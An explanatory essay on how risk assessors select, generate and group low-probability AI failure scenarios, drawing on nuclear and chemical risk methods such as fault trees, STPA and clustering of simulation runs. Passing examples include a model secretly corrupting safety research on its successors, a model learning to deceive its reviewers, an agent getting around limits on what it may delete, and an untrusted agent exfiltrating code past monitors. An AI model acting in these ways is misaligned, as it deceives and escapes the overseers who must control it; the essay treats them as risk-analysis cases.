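# Choosing which low-probability AI failure scenarios to analyse

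## Failure scenarios and why there are too many to analyse

Risk assessment for advanced AI means working out, before any harm occurs, how AI systems might cause harm, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The companies that build the most capable models do this work, as do regulators and outside researchers. Anyone can describe thousands of ways such a system could do damage, most of them improbable, but studying even one carefully takes a good deal of expert time. Assessors therefore have to choose which scenarios to analyse, and their final risk estimate doesn't account for the ones they leave out.

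Researchers often choose which scenarios to analyse without a written rule. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews published attempts to quantify AI risk and finds that what researchers quantify depends more on what they can measure than on any causal account of which risks deserve priority.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers by drawing up a table in which each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. Risk, on this definition, is the whole table:

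*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

This looks almost too simple to be worth stating, but it rules out a common shorthand. People often say that risk is probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought the phrase misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". Multiplication makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion equal to the certain loss of $1 million, and few finance directors would treat those alike. To show the whole risk at once, the two men sorted the rows by damage and added up the probabilities from the worst row backwards. That gives, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much, and the result is a curve. An average discards the curve's shape, including the far end where the rare disasters sit. (The addition works only if no event falls into two rows, a condition that is easy to state and hard to meet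 for AI.)

A *failure scenario* is a sequence of events that leads from an initial cause to a specified harm. For example, an employee asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to free some disk space. The agent mistakes the backups for unneeded files and deletes them, a drive then fails, and the company loses a year of accounts. A general claim such as "AI could be bad for business" is not a failure scenario, because it has no steps to which anyone could assign a probability.

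A *hazard* is a condition or capability that can lead to harm if other things also go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone but poses a much greater risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat than to a passenger on a large liner. A model's skill at finding flaws in software is also a hazard. The risk it creates depends on who can use the model, what they attack and how well the target's owners have defended it.

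A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. Touzet and colleagues use the term "threat modelling" mainly for cases where an adversary intends the harm, such as a cyber criminal or a terrorist group. People in AI safety often use "threat model" more loosely, and the "who or what" can be the AI model itself. One threat model usually covers many failure scenarios. For example, "a criminal gang uses a model to write extortion software and attacks hospitals" could describe any gang, any hospital and any piece of extortion software.

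Finally, a *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which severe risks from its most capable models it tracks and how it responds to them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers currently set capability thresholds, attach protective measures to each, and test whether their models have reached them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that these thresholds are proxies for risk and don't express the likelihood or severity of any harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, developers mostly watch hazards, and each company chooses which ones by its own criteria.

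### How the scenarios multiply

Murray and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, divide deliberate misuse by who attacks (the actor), whom they attack (the target) and how (the vector). Five kinds of attacker, ten kinds of target and eight methods make 400 combinations. If it also matters whether the attacker reaches the model through a company's website or runs a downloaded copy, there are 800. The team's own categories gave 560 combinations for cyber attacks alone.

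Accident scenarios also multiply, though for a different reason. If a course of events has ten points at which things can go one of two ways, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths, and with twenty such points it has over a million. Most of those paths may end harmlessly, but analysts can only know that by examining them or finding an argument that covers many at once.

There is also no natural place to stop dividing scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick noted that an entry such as "pipe break" is a category that includes breaks of every kind and size, each doing slightly different damage. The length of a list of scenarios therefore depends partly on how finely its author divided them.

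*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest published collections of AI risks, an MIT database that held 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks as of 30 March 2026. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 sources. Three expansions then took it past 1,700 by December 2025. The database grew because its maintainers read more frameworks and each one added entries, so the growth does not mean that the dangers of AI doubled.

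As a count of failure scenarios, 1,725 is wrong in both directions. It is too high because the sources overlap, and Slattery and colleagues themselves observe that different writers use different words for identical concerns. It is also far too low, because the entries are categories of risk and not sequences of events. The classification scheme on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page gives an idea of how much room there is inside them. It has 24 subject areas, one of which takes in cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm together. It also sorts risks by cause, with three questions:

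- Did an AI system, a human or something else bring the risk about?
- Was the outcome intended, unintended or unspecified?
- Did it arise before deployment, after it, or at no stated time?

Three questions with three possible answers each give 27 causal types, and combining these with 24 areas gives 648 cells. The cells don't specify details such as the attacker, company or city, so each can cover many scenarios. They also don't account for combinations of risks, and 1,725 entries can form almost 1.5 million pairs.

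A long list of scenarios can also seem complete when it isn't. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that taxonomies may give this false impression where empirical data are missing.

However, a full analysis takes a lot of work. In the method of Murray and colleagues, analysts break each scenario into steps and ask experts to estimate every quantity in it at about five levels of AI capability. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. For a scenario with twelve quantities, each expert would have to make about sixty estimates before the discussion. The team warns that finer detail can quickly make the work impractical, and accepts that modelling every scenario is neither possible nor necessary.

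Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accidents at American nuclear plants, questioned whether an incomplete analysis was worth having. They argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the premise but denied that it counted against reactors in particular, since any alternative to building reactors would need its own analysis, with the same gap. They proposed adding a row labelled "other" to the table of scenarios and estimating its probability as for any other row. Some evidence for that estimate is always available, because a scenario that had already happened would have its own row, so nothing in the "other" row has happened yet.

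A record without unforeseen accidents is more reassuring if it is long and the system has stayed the same. Decades without such an accident in reactors of one design are much more informative than a few months without one in an AI model that its developer is about to replace.

### What "low probability" can mean

The chance of being dealt a royal flush in five cards is about one in 650,000. Anyone who knows what is in the deck can calculate it, and more study will not change it. A thoughtful person might also say there is a one in a thousand chance that, some time next year, an AI model will secretly corrupt its developer's safety research on later models. That probability is higher on paper, but it is a different kind of number, a measure of how strongly someone believes something about which very little is known.

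Kaplan and Garrick distinguished between frequency and probability. A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials and can be measured, at least in principle, while a *probability* is a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. To show how much knowledge matters, they described a case in Los Angeles in which someone had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, the man would have said of course not. The low probability he assigned to being harmed accurately reflected what he knew, but it did not reduce the danger.

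In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, Paté‐Cornell (2012) applied the same distinction to two popular images. The perfect storm, a rare coincidence of familiar conditions, stands for *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance. The black swan stands for *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. She complained that people in industry and government had used both images as an excuse to wait for an accident before addressing the risk.

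A single figure can conceal which kind is meant. Suppose two scenarios each have a probability of 0.001 for the coming year. For the first, a long and steady record shows that the event happens about once in a thousand years. The second has no record, but the analysts are 99% sure that the event cannot happen, and they give the remaining 1% to a theory on which it happens about one year in ten. Since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, both scenarios have the same figure in the table.

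Then each event happens once. The first estimate barely moves, because it already allowed for the event to happen occasionally. The second rises a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, because the event has refuted the theory in which the analysts had put nearly all their confidence. A good experiment might have refuted it earlier and with less harm. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for this in a second version of their definition, which replaces the single probability in each row with a curve showing how much belief the analyst gives to each possible frequency. The curve for the first scenario has a narrow spike at one in a thousand, while the curve for the second has a tall spike at zero and a small one at one in ten.

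Most low probabilities in AI risk are of the second kind. Touzet and colleagues trace the uncertainty largely to incomplete knowledge: there is little historical data, outsiders have limited access to the models, and even developers cannot predict a model's behaviour from its design, because its inner workings were produced by an optimisation process rather than specified by an engineer. Published forecasts differ widely, as one would expect under those conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts experts' estimate of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. By the institute's account, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has given a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The forecasts cover somewhat different periods, but that does not explain the gap, because extinction is a narrower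 event than catastrophe and should be less likely. Forecasters estimating a frequency from a shared record would not disagree this much.

"Too unlikely to study" is therefore an ambiguous reason for dropping a scenario. It can mean that good records show the event is rare, which may be a sound reason to drop it, or that nobody knows much about the event, which is closer to a reason to study it.

### The two errors of screening

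*Screening* means using a quick test to decide which scenarios to analyse fully and which to drop. Murray and colleagues, for instance, favour attacks that have been common in the past and remove implausible pairings, such as amateur hackers against well-guarded defence targets. They also keep a few novel scenarios, which a test based only on past attacks would tend to reject.

Any quick test will sometimes drop a scenario that matters or waste scarce effort on one that doesn't. A manager can learn from the wasted effort, because it produces a long report that changes nobody's mind. Wrongly dropping a scenario leaves almost no evidence unless the harm occurs, because nobody studies the scenario after it is dropped. An organisation that learns only from its visible mistakes will therefore tend to make its test stricter and drop more scenarios.

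If the team can add staff as needed, a looser test for choosing scenarios misses fewer that matter but wastes more analysis on those that don't. With a fixed budget, wasted analyses can also cause misses, because each one takes the place of an analysis of a scenario that might have mattered.

Suppose a team has six scenarios but only enough staff to analyse three. **Every number in the table is invented** to show how different selection rules behave, and none is an estimate of real risk.

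| | Scenario | Probability per year | Harm if it happens (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An AI agent wipes a company's records | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | Attackers use AI to help them strike a power grid | 0.01 | 50 |
| C | Someone uses AI to help cause a pandemic | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| D | A model corrupts safety research on its successors | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| E | AI agents belonging to several firms together crash a market | 0.0001 | 2,000 |
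| F | A speculative chain of events ends in human extinction | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ (notional) |

The table is a set of triplets in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, but it omits the row for "other". There are twenty ways to pick three scenarios from it. The harm in row F is notional because extinction has no market price. The figure used, 10¹⁰ billion dollars, is tens of thousands of times annual world economic output, and another author could defend one a thousand times larger or smaller.

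The probabilities differ in how much evidence could support them, as well as in size. A real team could check its figure for A against companies' records of lost data, and could base part of its figure for C on the history of epidemics and laboratory accidents. It would have very little evidence for D, although C and D are both assigned a probability of 0.001.

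## Drawing up the list of candidate scenarios

Selection begins when the team writes the list, here scenarios A to F, because the team can only choose from what is on it. If the team had overlooked D, in which a model corrupts safety research on its successors, no rule for picking three of the other five scenarios could have selected it.

People working on AI have mostly drawn up their lists of candidate scenarios through discussion. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) reviewed developers' frontier safety frameworks and found that they described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method of identifying hazards. Engineers in older industries have several such methods. In most of them, analysts ask a fixed set of questions about every part of a system, including the parts that nobody was worried about.

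The methods are easiest to compare on one small system. This comparison uses the AI agent that frees disk space, with the added assumption that it must send the employee a list of files for approval before it deletes anything.

### Four engineering methods

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant section by section, notes what should happen in each (so many litres a minute through this pipe, say) and tries a standard set of guide words on it, such as "no", "more", "part of", "reverse" and "late". For each word, the team asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. Here are four of the words applied to the agent's request for approval:

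- **No:** the request never arrives, and the agent treats silence as consent.
- **More:** the request lists 40,000 files, and the employee approves them all unread.
- **Part of:** the request gives the names of folders but not their contents.
- **Late:** the request arrives after the agent has started deleting.

Much of the method's appeal is that getting this far takes more patience than imagination. But a guide word describes a departure from the design, so the team can easily miss harm that occurs when everything goes to plan. If the employee reads the list carefully, mistakes the backups for old copies and approves, nothing has departed from the design. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, add that traditional methods depend on the team's experience and struggle when several things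 go wrong at once.

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the components. Analysts list them, write down every way each can fail, and trace the effects up to the whole system. An extended version also scores the failures so that the worst get attention first. The agent might have a component that labels files as needed or unneeded. This component could label a backup as unneeded, which would put the backup on the list for deletion, or label everything as needed, which would only leave the disk full.

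This method can miss combinations of failures because analysts consider each one separately. Losing a backup does no harm while the original drive works, and a drive failure does little harm while there is a backup. An analyst could therefore mark both as minor and not notice that together they destroy the accounts.

It is also hard to say what the components of an AI system are. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet do this well for a neural network, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out. Touzet and colleagues give an example in which the "component" is the whole training process meant to make a model behave well, and the failure mode is that the model learns to deceive its reviewers. That is a reasonable entry, but an analyst would already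 have to know about deception to write it down.

Analysts building a fault tree work in the opposite direction. They begin with a loss and ask what could have caused it, joining the causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where one is enough. Let *T* be the permanent loss of the company's accounts. It happens if the drive fails (*D*) and the agent has deleted the backups. The agent deletes them if it mislabels them (*M*) and either the employee approves without looking (*E*) or somebody has switched the approval step off (*S*):

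*T* = *D* AND *M* AND (*E* OR *S*)

Multiplying this out gives two *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the loss: {*D*, *M*, *E*} and {*D*, *M*, *S*}. The tree includes the combination that the previous method missed. Both cut sets require three things to go wrong. A colleague then remembers that anyone with the administrator's password can wipe the drive and the backups together. This adds a cut set with only one event, so the first tree made the company look safer than it was.

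Analysts only draw a fault tree for a loss they have already named, and they can only include the causes they know about. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system can also find new routes to failure while it is running, which a diagram of known component failures won't contain.

STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, treats safety as a matter of control. Mylius sets out four stages. Analysts first name the losses that they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In the third stage they take each command, or *control action*, and ask whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways:

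- **Nobody gives it.** The employee sees the agent deleting the wrong files and doesn't stop it.
- **Giving it causes a hazard.** The agent orders the deletion of the only backup.
- **It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The agent deletes the old backup before the new one is complete.
- **It lasts too long or not long enough.** The IT department gives the agent permission to delete files for an afternoon and leaves it in place for a year.

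The fourth stage is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the agent might delete the old backup too early because the backup program reports "complete" once it has queued the files for copying, and the agent takes this to mean that the copy exists. Both programs are working as their makers intended, so an analyst looking for broken components could easily miss this scenario. The result still depends on the diagram and on the losses named at the start, and STPA does not supply probabilities.

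### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001 and was part-funded by the European Commission, tested how much the choice of method matters in practice. Seven teams from six countries independently analysed the same chemical installation, and two research centres, Risø National Laboratory in Denmark and the EU's Joint Research Centre, compared the results. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that eleven teams had tried something similar a decade earlier and reached very different answers, but the organisers could not analyse the reasons in enough detail. This time the organisers compared the work stage by stage.

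The installation was a real ammonia store supplying a fertiliser plant. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, made one visit and could ask the staff questions. The organisers invented the site's surroundings to conceal its identity, and made them more crowded than the real ones so that differences between the teams would be clear.

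Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams used exactly the same method to identify hazards. Some worked down from a major accident, others worked up from deviations and faults as in HAZOP, and others used checklists based on past accidents. To shorten their lists, most teams dropped the scenarios with the mildest consequences, however frequent, and kept very improbable ones if their consequences were in the worst category.

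All seven teams found the accidents that the group considered most severe, but each team also had scenarios that others lacked. The final report, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), states that the selections "differ substantially in detail". The group had to agree on eleven reference scenarios before it could compare the teams' calculations.

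The teams' agreement on the worst accidents is encouraging, within limits. The comparison covered only accidents that at least one team had thought of, so it could not reveal a disaster that all seven had overlooked. The teams could also draw on decades of accidents at similar plants, which assessors of a new AI model cannot do. Lauridsen and colleagues warn against extending the result to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify possible hazards and ways to prevent them.

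The teams' estimates of how often the same event would happen were much further apart. For three of the events, the lowest and highest figures were as follows:

| Event | First estimates (per year) | After agreeing on plant data (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| The refrigerated tank ruptures | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A particular 10-inch pipe breaks | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
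| The arm connecting a truck breaks or comes loose | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ |

Much of the gap for the pipe arose because the teams had assumed different pipe lengths and hours of use. Once they agreed on these, a 20,000-fold range shrank to about sixfold. The range for the truck connection was still 14,000-fold because of one team, which had split the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. The team could find failure data only for the first and had to guess the others, and the guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. It may have been, but a team that leaves out a cause gives it a probability of zero, unless the team's data happen to include that cause.

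Teams that used the same name for a scenario did not always analyse the same event. For "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the ammonia, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof opened. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the factors that made the risk figures uncertain. They gave the definition of the scenario five stars, more than any other factor, and differences in the teams' initial qualitative analyses two. Hourtolou, who wrote *Analyse des risques et prévention des accidents majeurs (DRA-007)* (2002) for the French institute that took part, likewise concluded that expert judgement accounted for more of the variation than anything else.

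All this affected the overall results. The teams' estimates of the number of people affected in a single accident, at a frequency of one in 100,000 years, ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. The analysts were experienced and knew the tank's size and contents. An entry such as "humans lose control of an AI system" leaves far more room for people to agree on the words but analyse different things.

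### Methods adapted to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, propose *aspect-oriented hazard analysis*, which does not require examining the model's internals. It begins with four broad categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life in which harm could occur. A taxonomy divides these categories into groups and then into single aspects, and attaches clusters of hazards and individual hazards to them. The individual hazards are only examples, so assessors have to add those that apply to the system they are assessing.

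Assessors then use the taxonomy in three ways. One is *bottleneck analysis*, in which they set one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed and ask what new harm becomes possible. For the clean-up agent, they might choose access and ask what it could destroy if it had the same skills but could reach every drive in the company.

The second exercise separates harm through incompetence from harm through competence. An agent might incompetently mistake backups for rubbish, or it might competently meet its target for free space by getting around the limits on what it may delete, which could be worse. Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards of competence to cause the larger harms. They also think these hazards are harder to find, because standard measures such as accuracy detect errors but not success at the wrong thing.

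In the third exercise, assessors look for aspects that are dangerous in combination. They work through pairs, but there are too many larger groups to check one by one, so for those they rely on threats that people already know about or can think up.

The method deliberately favours breadth over depth. The team says it is often better to have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The categories overlap on purpose, so that a hazard missed under one heading may turn up under another. This overlap is sensible for finding scenarios, though somebody has to remove the duplicates later.

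Mylius applied STPA, largely unchanged, to a published sketch of a safety argument. The sketch describes an AI company that does internal research with an agent it does not fully trust and wants to stop the agent from sending confidential code outside. The control structure included the staff, the agent, its monitoring programs and the people who review its work. Mylius chose four of the many unsafe control actions the analysis produced and wrote a loss scenario for each. In one, staff detect a problem but delay a shutdown because a research project is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, a command works only partly, the rest of the system operates as if it had worked fully, and nobody has arranged a check.

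The first of these would be hard to find by testing the model, because the fault lies in how the company makes decisions. The exercise is only modest evidence for STPA, though. The original sketch did not aim to be exhaustive, so its gaps were not hard to find, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same ones. A fairer test would resemble ASSURANCE, with several teams applying different methods to one AI system.

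Mascia and colleagues' system, HaGen, has language models write the scenarios. It uses NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a collection of voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation. The analyst specifies an outcome, such as a crew diverting to another airport. The model returns contributing factors, like bad weather or a failed component, and a short account of how they combined.

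The team tested three small models in twelve set-ups, with 200 attempts in each. An attempt failed if the output broke the required format, used disallowed categories or described the wrong outcome. Failure rates ran from 4% to 98%, and extra training on past reports usually raised them. The team chose a set-up with a 13% failure rate, which gave the model three real reports before it wrote its own. The set-up with the 4% rate produced scenarios less like real events.

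To measure realism, the team held back 1,993 real reports and compared each generated scenario with the closest of them. On a scale where 0 means identical factors and 1 means none in common, the chosen set-up averaged 0.54. This was not statistically different from the results of six specialised algorithms, though all of them differed from choosing factors at random. In a second version, HaGen+, one of those algorithms chose the factors and the language model only wrote the story. This eliminated the invalid outputs and made the stories' quality much more consistent.

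The measure of success is a problem for finding rare disasters because a scenario scores well if it resembles something that has already happened and that someone survived to report. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophes are under-represented in the reports. They use "novel" to describe a scenario with a new combination of factors, not a previously unknown kind of failure. Larger and newer models should make fewer formatting mistakes, but they would not change what is in the reports.

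### Too many scenarios to use

A common complaint about systematic methods is that they produce so much paperwork that the important risks are hard to find. Mylius discusses it as the objection that STPA is too "process-heavy" for an industry in a hurry. Arithmetic supports the complaint. Mylius's example has at least 24 control actions, so asking four questions about each makes at least 96 questions. If every question turned up two unsafe actions, and each of those had three possible explanations (both figures are invented), there would be at least 576 loss scenarios for one threat model at one company. At sixty estimates per scenario, each expert would have to make at least 34,560 estimates. Language models make it less work to produce such a list, but the experts still have to work through it.

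Mylius replies that analysts need not follow up everything. Because they record which hazards and losses each unsafe action could lead to, they can pick the loss that worries them most and follow up only the actions that could lead to it. Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made with hindsight, but it suggests that a partial analysis can be useful.

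A short list of scenarios from a workshop has the same gaps as an STPA table, but readers can't see them. Suppose a workshop produces twelve scenarios, and a reviewer wonders whether anyone considered a stop command that arrives too late. The reviewer can't tell whether the participants judged it harmless or never thought of it. An STPA table has a cell for that question, and anyone can see if it is empty.

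A completed table covers only the questions the analysts chose to ask. Mylius's example covers the period after deployment and treats the internet as outside the system. The six losses it lists, including intellectual property, reputation and money, all fall on the AI company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security. Without them, a team could fill in every cell and still have no scenario in which the main victims are members of the public. The ASSURANCE teams addressed this kind of gap by combining methods with different starting points. An AI company could do the same by drawing a fault tree for some harm to the public and checking whether its causes appear in the control diagram.

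## Grouping scenarios so that one can stand for many

A team with 576 loss scenarios and time to analyse a dozen could discard most of them, or it could look for scenarios similar enough for one analysis to cover several. A *scenario group* is a set of scenarios that analysts treat as one because they share a cause, a sequence of events or an outcome. The *representative scenario* is the member they analyse on behalf of the rest. Grouping keeps every scenario in the analysis and counts its probability, but the quality of the result depends on how closely the representative resembles the other scenarios in its group.

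### How nuclear analysts shorten the list

Kaplan and Garrick's entry "pipe break" could cover many different breaks. Nuclear analysts stop dividing it when the breaks in each group would all need the same response from the plant. After any upset, the operators and safety systems have to stop the chain reaction, keep water over the core, remove the heat the fuel still produces after shutdown, and keep radioactive material inside the building. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, called *initiating events*, and group those that place the same demands on these safety functions.

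Large and small breaks go into different groups because they require different pumps. A large break drains the reactor quickly but also lets the pressure fall, so low-pressure pumps can refill it. A small break leaves the pressure high, so the plant needs its high-pressure pumps. A relief valve that sticks open may go in the same group as small breaks, because it loses water at a similar rate and requires the same pumps.

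For each group the analysts draw an *event tree*, a diagram that starts from the initiating event and splits wherever a safety function can work or fail. Three functions could give 2³ = 8 paths. If the failure of any one function is enough to damage the core, only four matter, one for each function that might fail first and one on which all three work. The analysts multiply probabilities along each path. If a small break happens once in 1,000 years and the high-pressure pumps fail one time in 1,000 (both figures are invented), the path through both occurs once in a million years. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, identify the Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

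A plant's trees can still contain thousands of paths that end in core damage, so analysts group the paths again, this time by the condition of the plant when the damage occurs. They consider whether the pressure in the reactor is high or low, whether the building is sealed, and whether its water sprays work. Paths that match on these conditions share a *plant damage state*, whatever started them, and the state's frequency is the sum of their frequencies. Analysts then use this much shorter list of states to work out how much radioactivity might escape. They therefore choose a grouping to suit what they are studying, sorting by the safeguards needed when they study the safeguards and by the state of the plant when they study what could leak out of it.

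The scenario that represents a group should be at least as bad as every other member. Analysts take the consequences from the representative and the frequency from the whole group, so any error should overstate the risk. The worst member can be hard to identify. In a nuclear reactor, for example, a bigger pipe break loses water faster, but a smaller one may keep the low-pressure pumps from working. If no member is worst in every respect, analysts can split the group or invent a case that combines the worst features of several members.

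The US Department of Energy used much broader groups in 2008, when it applied for a licence to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had to consider periods of up to a million years, and nobody could list every sequence of events over such a time. It used four *scenario classes*, defined mainly by cause:

- **Nominal:** nothing disruptive happens, and the waste containers slowly corrode.
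- **Early failure:** a container, or the shield that keeps water off it, has a defect from manufacture or handling.
- **Igneous:** molten rock enters the tunnels or erupts through them.
- **Seismic:** an earthquake shakes the containers, or a fault moves and damages them.

The department estimated the radiation dose from each class, weighted it by the class's probability, and added the results. For molten rock entering the tunnels, the model used a worst case and assumed that every container was ruined. For earthquakes, it instead drew many random histories, with tremors of different strengths at different times, and averaged over them. Sampling takes more computing, but analysts do not have to decide in advance which earthquake is worst. Broad classes also help prevent a team from splitting a scenario so finely that every piece falls below a probability cut-off.

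### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Analysts who draw event trees choose their groups before they calculate. They can instead run an accident hundreds of times in a simulator, varying the timing of events, and look for groups in the results. Mandelli, Yilmaz and colleagues (2013) did this in *Scenario clustering and dynamic probabilistic risk assessment*, using the *mean shift* algorithm. In one of their examples, an aircraft hits a sodium-cooled reactor and destroys three of its four cooling towers. A repair crew restores the towers one at a time while the core heats up. The runs differ in when the crew arrives and how long each repair takes.

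Mean shift works as follows:

1. Describe each run by a list of numbers, such as the core temperature at 100 successive moments. Each run is then a point in a space of 100 dimensions, and similar runs lie close together.
2. Start at the point *x* of one run and move to the weighted average of all the runs, giving more weight to those nearby:

   *m*(*x*) = Σᵢ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*) *x*ᵢ ÷ Σᵢ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*)

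Here the *x*ᵢ are the runs, *K* is a weight that shrinks with distance, and the *bandwidth* *h* sets how far away a run can be and still count as near.
3. Repeat from the new point until it stops moving, at a place where the runs are most crowded.
4. Do the same from every run. Runs that end at the same place form a cluster.

Mean-shift clustering moves points towards regions of higher density. *Stochastic mean-shift clustering* (Lapidot, Sepulcre and Trigano, 2025) describes a variant that moves randomly chosen points in that direction by partial steps.

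The analyst does not have to specify the number of clusters, but the choice of *h* largely determines that number. For example, suppose the core peaks at 700, 710, 720, 980 and 1,000 kelvin in five runs, and that it fails at 1,000. For simplicity, every run within a distance *h* counts equally. With *h* = 50, the points settle at 710 and 990, giving two clusters. With *h* = 300, they all settle at 822, giving one. Even the narrower setting has a problem, because the centre of the hotter cluster, 990, is safe although one of its two runs fails.

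Mandelli, Smith and colleagues (2013) report in *Dynamic PRA* that clustering reduced 610 simulation runs of an aircraft crash to four groups, each with a representative. Clustering also exposed runs in which the simulator had gone beyond the conditions it was valid for. Other runs looked safe only because the simulation had stopped before the core got hot enough to fail. An analyst who sorted the runs by final result alone would have counted these as successes.

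The number four depends heavily on how the analysts described the runs. Maljovec, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Data Through Topology-Based Clustering*, took 609 of the runs, of which 132 had reached the failure temperature. They used a different algorithm, which groups runs according to how the outcome rises and falls as the inputs change. They looked at the maximum temperature each time but described the runs in three ways:

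| Description of each run | Groups found |
|---|---|
| Time from the crash to the crew's arrival and to each repair | 2 |
| Time between one of these events and the next | 5, one of them a single run |
| The whole temperature history | 4 |

Where several groupings seemed equally good, the team picked one arbitrarily. It regards the results as complementary views of the same data. In *Analyzing Simulation-Based PRA Data Through Traditional and Topological Clustering*, a later study of a power failure at another type of reactor, Maljovec, Liu and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion about two kinds of clustering. That is fine for someone who wants to understand a reactor, but less so for someone who will study only one run from each group. The 2013 study also suggests that the highest or lowest member of a cluster may be more useful than its centre, which brings the algorithm closer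 to the older nuclear rule.

Kim and Kang (2018), in *Pattern Identification of Dynamic Event Tree Scenarios with Clustering*, applied a stricter test. They simulated 2,500 accidents at a pressurised-water reactor, each starting with a small break in a cooling pipe, and grouped them with an algorithm that uses an actual run as the centre of each cluster. Within each cluster, they counted the runs in which the core failed and those in which it survived, and treated the smaller number as errors. They increased the number of clusters until there were no errors, which required 53 clusters. These contained about 47 runs each on average, compared with about 150 in the four-group result for the aircraft crash.

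Their clusters also reveal a cause of core failure that an engineer would have missed by studying only a typical case. In most of the clusters where the core failed, the first emergency injection pump started late, on average more than 5,800 seconds after the break. But in three of them a pump was available straight away, and the core failed because certain steam valves stayed shut for around 5,000 seconds.

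Researchers in automated driving cluster traffic recordings for similar reasons. Watanabe, Malý and colleagues use clustering to choose representative crashes and near-crashes for a catalogue. *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving* applies it to highway driving, partly to avoid redundant tests, but says it is unclear how to define the space of scenarios or how much of it the tests cover. Zamalieva, Jankovsky and colleagues (2014) apply clustering to deliberate wrongdoing, grouping scenarios of nuclear proliferation in *Automated Selection of Number of Clusters for Determining Proliferation Resistance Measures*.

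All these teams started with a large set of runs or recordings, so clustering saved them time reading the data but not the work of producing it. Assessors have neither a trusted simulator nor a large collection of recorded cases for most of the severe AI failures that worry them.

### Searching for the conditions that lead to failure

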